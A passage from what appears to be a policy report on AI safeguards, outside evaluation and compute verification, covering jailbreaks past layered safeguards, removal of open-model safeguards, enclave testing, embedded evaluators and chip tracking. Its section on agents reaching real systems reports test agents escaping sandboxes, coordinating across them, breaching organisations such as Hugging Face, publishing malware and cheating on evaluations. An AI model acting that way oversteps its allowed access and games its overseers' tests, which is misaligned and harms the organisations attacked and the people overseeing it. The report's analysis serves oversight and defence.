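That is about 500 attacks in 10,000, 50 times as many as before. A fourth layer that missed the same attacks would make almost no difference. Real results could be worse, because an attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time.

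An estimate of the combined miss rate can also be too high. If a developer designed the three layers to cover one another's weaknesses, there might be no attack that all three miss. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the three together can miss anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Testers can multiply rates correctly if they test each layer on the attacks that got past the ones before it:

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail)

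In the example with the shared blind spot, these rates are 10%, 53% and 95%, which again multiply to about 5%. A developer that reports only how each layer performs on its own leaves out the important information, which is how the layers perform together.

In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give forbidden answers, but OpenAI reports that the monitoring model identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. In the cyber tests, UK AISI used a jailbreak to obtain forbidden content despite the combined safeguards.

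### Protecting a model that anyone can change

Most of these layers do not work on open-weight models. Users run their own copies, so they can switch off a monitoring model, and the developer cannot ban them or fix a weakness after release. RAND found that users can also cheaply remove the model's own safeguards. In its July 2026 tests, UK AISI met little resistance from two leading open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few repeat attempts got past this.

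A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the University of Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and UK AISI removed text related to dual-use biology from language models' training data. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training, known as fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 steps (each a single update to the model's parameters) on 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had typically lasted a few dozen steps.

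Co-author Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The evidence supports this only up to the amount of fine-tuning the team tried, which the announcement compares to studying up to 25,000 papers. That much training is inexpensive. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 300 million tokens take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours, which would cost roughly $26 at $3 an hour. The result shows that the protection withstands fine-tuning on a small budget, but not how well it would withstand fine-tuning on a large one.

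In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of undoing a safeguard. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Strict filtering worked better in larger models. However, fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

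The two studies used different kinds of model and different data, so the second does not refute the first. Together they suggest that "10,000 steps" is a poor unit for a regulator. A more useful test would continue until the protection failed and measure how much money, data and skill it took to restore the dangerous ability. Data may be the larger obstacle, since the attacker who spent $80 already had the relevant sequences and knew how to train the model.

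Filtering also works better for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can hardly find every harmful document in very large datasets, and that strong coding skills are useful for both ordinary work and cyberattacks. Filtering out everything useful to a hacker would probably make a programming assistant worse.

### The case for open release

Open-weight models have benefits that closed ones cannot easily match. Organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Open models also increase competition and let more people examine how a system works. Some safety research, including Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, also depends on them.

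The security advantage of closed models also varies. UK AISI took about as long to break some poorly defended closed systems as to break open ones. A government would struggle to justify restricting open release on safety grounds while ignoring those systems. Still, developers can improve a closed model's defences later, but they cannot recall an open model.

### How much time a restriction buys

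Keeping a dangerous model closed may only delay misuse until an open model catches up. UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

The institute tested models on 70 short tasks that required particular cyber skills, and on simulated networks where they had to carry out a whole attack. It then looked for the earlier closed model that had performed about as well.

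| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The 4-to-7-month range is for the best open model, GLM-5.2. The gap is longer for extended attacks, which are probably closer to real ones, but UK AISI had fewer of these tests and treats them as weaker evidence. Its estimates for general ability in 2025 showed a similar pattern, with a gap of 4 months on a set of mainstream benchmarks and 8 months on METR's time horizons.

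The method can only date abilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the July estimate does not predict when open models will match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had done three months earlier. This does not show that Kimi K3 had caught up, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

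Restricting a single open model would delay access to its abilities by less than these gaps suggest. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was then the strongest open model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, beat it. A government that blocked only GLM-5.2 would have delayed access to that level of ability by one or two months.

Safeguards on a closed model could give defenders the full 4 to 7 months before open models catch up, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", but the time only helps if defenders use it. Suppose an institute takes one month to test a new model and warn companies, and the companies take another four to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. They finish two months early if an open model catches up after seven months, but a month late if it catches up after four. Attacks may also become cheaper once open models catch up. At advertised prices, a long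 run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The buffer also depends on the closed model's safeguards lasting that long. UK AISI's experts took six hours to break the version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that they tested, so a government counting on a buffer of several months would need to know how quickly OpenAI could find and close the next breach.

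## Giving outside evaluators access and containing what they test

Outside evaluators can test only what a developer gives them, as UK AISI's incomplete check of GPT-5.5's safeguards showed. Developers have reasons to give little, since more access puts trade secrets at risk and can mean that outsiders run powerful models with the safeguards off, sometimes in tests that call for a cyberattack. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computers of real organisations. A government that relies on outside testing needs to know how much the evaluators can see and whether anyone can contain the systems they test.

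### Levels of access

| What the evaluator receives | Questions it can help answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How well do the model and its safeguards work for an ordinary user? | Little that is secret, though the developer can record the test questions |
| An early version, or one without safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? | An unreleased model and dangerous answers, if someone steals the evaluator's login |
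| The model's full written reasoning | Did the model cheat or recognise the test? | Text that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Parameters and activations, with permission to train the model | Is the model hiding an ability? | The model itself, if a copy gets out |
| Training records, earlier versions and monitoring logs | Did training reward bad behaviour, and has the model misbehaved inside the company? | Training methods and possibly customers' data |
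| Internal documents and staff | Does the evidence support the developer's safety claims, and do staff follow the company's rules? | Business plans, legal advice and the identity of staff who speak frankly |

An evaluator can have one kind of access without the ones above it in the table. For example, it can interview staff without running the model. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It used the models through an API, an interface that passes requests to the developer's computers, so OpenAI did not have to hand over the parameters.

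Early access gives testers time to prepare. In 2025, CAISI previewed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, before testing the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the preview helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and CAISI later found two new security flaws.

Access to parameters matters most when a model may be hiding abilities. Training exposed hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, but an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot train the model.

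Documents and interviews let an evaluator check the developer's reasoning. When METR (2025) reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, it received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, faults that more tests of the model would not have revealed.

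The developer still chooses which documents to share. METR has since argued that evaluators who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions (reported in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

### Running a test that neither side can see

In an ordinary test, either the developer hands over its model and risks a leak, or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, which could train on them. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, are studying ways to avoid this choice. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced their research agreement in March. The agreement covers cases in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the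 partners will use OpenMined's software, PySyft. NIST described the project's aims but reported no results.

A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August used the same software. It relied on an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. A test in an enclave works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator submits a program that will put the questions to the model. Both sides approve it, and agree which results will leave the enclave and who will receive them.
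2. The developer encrypts the model's parameters and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The computer loads the approved program into the enclave. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program, called a hash, and signs it.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, it sends its key to the enclave.
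5. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and records the answers.
6. The agreed results leave the enclave, and the computer erases everything else.

The fingerprint lets each side trust a program running on a machine it does not control. With a 256-bit hash, an altered program has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, of producing the approved fingerprint by chance.

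Approving the program still requires care, because it handles the whole model and a dishonest evaluator could hide model parameters in the results. Limiting the size of the results reduces that risk. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a one-megabyte results file could contain at most about 1/16,000 of the model.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an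 earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and UK AISI used only the old public model GPT-2 and a public biology dataset, so neither had confidential material to protect.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents double-blind evaluation as a way to prevent benchmark contamination, and it seems well suited to that. But the pilot ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep Google from reading their prompts. A government testing a developer it distrusts would probably want to use a machine that neither side controls. Someone also has to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

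The enclave also does not by itself let evaluators examine a model more deeply. In the pilot, evaluators worked with prompts and responses, much as they would through an API. An approved program could in principle also run a probe on the model's activations and return only the scores, which would provide some white-box evidence without handing over the model. Tests of agents would be harder to run inside the enclave, because agents need tools and often a network.

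### Legal protection, time and the right to publish

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can usually test only the public product, and the terms of service often forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. The developer can close their accounts. In the United States, they may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but this policy does not stop a developer from suing. It is also unclear whether testing a model for dangerous medical advice, for example, would count as security research.

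*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Developers would need a way to identify these researchers, because a request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. A university or other independent body could vouch for testers in advance. A developer can give permission only for its own systems, so its promise does not protect a tester from another company if the agent under test enters that company's computers.

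Staff who talk to evaluators may need protection too. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If they are, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the firings.

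Lack of time can limit what evaluators do with their access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's August report, so three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each.

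The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A longer visit would have let people check more of it.

Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still can't tell from that whether OpenAI changed anything. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

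Letting a company delay publication of an evaluator's findings is easier to justify than letting it veto publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Delay protects users when the problem is a security flaw, and security researchers commonly give companies a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix one. The argument for delay is weaker when evaluators find that a company broke its own safety rules, because publishing that finding does not give attackers anything to use.

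### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic on 12 September, and Sam Altman soon matched it for OpenAI. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it. The comparison is imperfect, as Anthropic admits, partly because a bank cannot choose its regulator.

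The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. One proposal would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. That would protect secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and METR now works with both companies.

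Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. To prevent leaks, METR keeps the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the models.

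Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Faculty and already has other business with Accenture.

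METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows what the new terms allow. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

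They still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain, so a second expert might have interpreted it differently. A government could reduce the problem by having its own institute read the unredacted version.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, the evaluators can receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes each assignment.

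| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; a team of six for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
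| Transluce, a research lab | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

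NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. thezvi agrees, noting that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He also thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and that the assessments are worth having. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects more strongly that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate.

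OpenAI calls this a first phase, and later ones may go further. For now, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer than OpenAI's to what both companies promised. Neither company is legally bound to continue, whereas the EU's AI Office can order a provider to give it access.

Apollo's publication terms are a reasonable compromise in one respect. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction on employee information guards against mistaken or malicious claims, but it also makes some problems hard to report, such as a manager's spoken instruction to rush a test, which may leave no other evidence.

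### When agents under test reached real systems

Evaluators usually run AI agents in a sandbox, which limits the agents' access to outside systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that agents under test had acted on real systems without permission.

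OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

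Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem to about two months before OpenAI's disclosure, when models in training gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also says OpenAI staff noticed agents in separate sandboxes communicating with each other.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in. Similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", but no court has yet tested that claim.

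Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the models breached three organisations and that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

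Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing after the first three breaches and announced on 31 August that it had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Outside evaluators can therefore also lose access after a containment failure, when they have most reason to want it.

That summer, UK AISI found an incident of its own during a routine cyber evaluation, in which agents took what it called "sustained" unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute is a government body with expertise in dangerous capabilities, yet it had much the same problem as the companies it tests, so moving evaluations from companies to the state would not by itself make them safe.

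Even a very reliable sandbox can fail when evaluators use it thousands of times. At UK AISI's usual ten runs per task, testing ten models on 70 tasks takes 7,000 runs. If an agent got out in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one escape would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^7,000 ≈ 50%

Making the sandbox ten times as reliable would reduce the chance to about 7%. The formula assumes that escapes are independent, but a single configuration error can expose every run. Agents also have an incentive to look for a way round the task. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

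### Securing tests without making them unrealistic

Evaluators can restrict an agent's tools, separate the machine it runs on from other machines, and cut or filter its network connection. They can also keep real passwords out of the environment, so an agent that escapes can access less. Having someone other than the test's designers check the set-up before a run also helps.

UK AISI had begun to test its own barriers before the incident. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for safely measuring whether agents can break out of one common type of sandbox. In July it described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for configuration errors. After the incident it changed how it secures its frontier evaluations, and on 1 October it published an update on those changes and the remaining work.

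Searching for known weaknesses cannot prove that a sandbox is secure. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. Evaluators also need monitoring that still works when the sandbox fails, and a way to stop every agent quickly. At OpenAI, a week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery that its agents were probably responsible. At Anthropic, about three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. Faster detection could have limited what followed each company's first breach, though it would not have prevented the breach itself.

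Enclaves could make it harder to contain an agent. They keep people from reading what is inside, but do not necessarily keep an agent from connecting to outside systems. If the developer cannot see the prompts or responses, it also cannot check them for signs of an attack. An enclave for testing agents would need an internal monitor that both the developer and the evaluator trust and that can stop the run.

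A sandbox is safest with no outside connection, but this makes tests less realistic because real attackers and their targets are connected. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved away from relying on public hacking puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software. These give an agent a more realistic target without involving a real organisation.

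A range can also include copies of selected software libraries and websites, so the agent can install common tools without using the internet. Building and updating the copies takes work, and the agent may still notice what is missing and recognise that it is in a test. UK AISI used a simulation to count GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks without endangering anyone, but the results cannot establish how often Astra would attempt them against real targets.

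Evaluators could test dangerous abilities in sealed environments and run ordinary tasks in connected ones, with safeguards switched on and staff monitoring the agents. The ordinary tasks would provide more realistic evidence about behaviour, but little about what the model could do in an attack. A sealed test may also underestimate that ability, since an attacker's agent could look up instructions or download a tool. Evaluators who publish a low score should say what the agent could not reach, so that regulators know isolation may have lowered the score.

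## Verifying what developers and states claim

Evaluators cannot tell from testing a model whether its developer, or a foreign government, has trained another one elsewhere. A law with a computing threshold, or a treaty that limits training, depends on claims such as "no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP took place at this site last year". To check such a claim without trusting the operator, a verifier has to find out which AI chips the site has, whether they stayed there, what they ran, and whether the operator left any chips or jobs undeclared.

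Arithmetic alone settles some cases. By Nvidia's published figures, its A100 chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. A thousand of them running at full speed for a year would do

1,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A site with only 1,000 A100s could not have exceeded 10²⁶ operations in a year, whatever its owner ran. A site with 100,000 could reach that total in about five weeks, so the verifier would also need to know what those chips were used for.

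### Counting chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could check that chips are where their owners say they are. An inspector starts with the export licence, the shipping records, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks, then goes to the site, compares a random sample of chips with the list, photographs them and reports any discrepancies.

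The inspector can check a small sample. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to sample about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes hardly change with the number of chips at the site.

But inspectors also have to recognise fakes. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work and that the people showing them are who they claim to be.

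They also propose a method that doesn't require a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much, since one study of 1,056 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI work) found that about 0.45% already needed replacing each year. Nobody yet uses return requests to enforce export controls.

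Return requests need a central register of chips and their owners, which BIS would first have to create. A register of American exports would also omit chips that another country makes for itself. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when visits to declared facilities failed to reveal a secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then began to consider a much wider range of information about each state. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines technical checks with staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which might expose an unlisted site.

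### Timing a signal

A location check by signal delay needs a trusted "landmark" server whose position the verifier knows. The server sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. If v is the signal's speed and t the round-trip time, the chip can be no farther away than

distance = v × t / 2

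Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so in that time a signal can reach a chip at most 1,500 km away and return. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that signals on the internet travel at about two-thirds of that speed. This lowers the limit to about 1,000 km for a chip connected by fibre. The chip is usually closer still, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

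A server in Singapore could use reply times to check a chip's reported location in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds at the speed of light and 20 through fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Hainan.

An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A smuggler would gain more from speeding replies up, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could make a chip appear closer than it is. A cautious verifier would therefore use the 1,500 km limit, which holds however fast the link is. Neither limit helps much near a border, because 50 km of fibre adds only half a millisecond to the round trip, which may be less than the normal variation in network delays.

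The check locates the key, which may no longer be in the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, and could then answer from an approved location while the chip works elsewhere. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of GPUs. An attacker could also take over a landmark server used in the location check. The check cannot follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be connected to a network to reply.

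Delay checks are closer to routine use than most other verification methods. Researchers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can verify the location of customers' chips, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This shows that tracking can work at scale when customers cooperate, but not how well the tool would resist smugglers.

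### Recognising training from power use

Chips in an approved location might still be running a prohibited job. Training repeats a distinctive cycle in which the chips process some data, work out how to adjust the model's parameters, update them and exchange results. In a large run, this makes a data centre's power use rise and fall about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, doesn't update the parameters.

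A classifier can learn the difference from labelled recordings of both. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from sensors built into the GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around the power cables of a single GPU. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe, but gives the detector recordings of permitted work only, so that it will flag anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole facility.

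| Study | Scale | Performance without disguises | Performance against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs at once | 98.2% accuracy; wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One GPU, 17 language models | 97% accuracy | High for most disguises, lower when small updates were mixed with inference |
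| Kimpson | One GPU, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows, across five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulation only | Detected at least 96% of runs, with 1% false alarms | Detected at least 87% of runs within a day, against the best disguise |

The built-in sensors are easy to read, but the operator's software reports the readings and could fabricate them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that such hardware does not exist yet. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem, but somebody has to install it and protect it from interference.

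False alarms could overwhelm inspectors at a large site. If 10,000 GPUs each raised one alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since Kimpson's detector was tested on only about half an hour of permitted inference, and the GPU was idle for most of the rest of the test. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of GPUs at once.

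With Kimpson's approach, the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The verifier records the permitted jobs on the operator's chips, fits a model to some of the recordings and uses others to set the alarm threshold. But a dishonest operator could run training during those recordings. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used for the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. No alarm revealed the problem, and the monitor still caught undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

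Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip ran something the operator had not declared, and the omission might be an honest mistake. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

A facility power meter doesn't require a probe on each GPU, and in the simulation it needed only two readings a second. The most effective way to disguise training was to vary the amount of work in each step, which blurred the rhythm in power use. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though far fewer runs went undetected for a whole day. In small-scale experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Because the meter detects the rhythm, it would also flag other work with a similar one. It has not yet been tested on a real data centre's power supply.

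### Estimating how much computing took place

A verifier can also use a power meter to limit total computing, whatever its purpose. The energy a site uses depends on the number of operations, the energy each takes, and overheads such as cooling. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose the declared work could honestly take anywhere from 80 to 120 units of energy. An operator who completes it with 80 can spend 40 on hidden work without raising suspicion. In general,

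hidden operations ≤ [(r₂ − r₁) × D + E] / r₀

where D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest plausible energy per declared operation, r₀ is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation, and E is the uncertainty in the overheads. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The table applies their results to 10,000 A100s running for a year, which could do about 10²⁶ operations.

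| What the verifier knows | Share of capacity | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the power reading, with every uncertainty in the operator's favour | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Only the power reading, against one specific way of matching the expected energy use | At least 0.41 | At least 4 × 10²⁵ |
| The power reading plus the strongest restrictions, including re-running the declared work | 0.059 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

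The first share exceeds 1 because the hidden work can use a faster number format. Only the last figure would rule out a hidden run above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and only if the meter is perfect and the operator did the work it declared.

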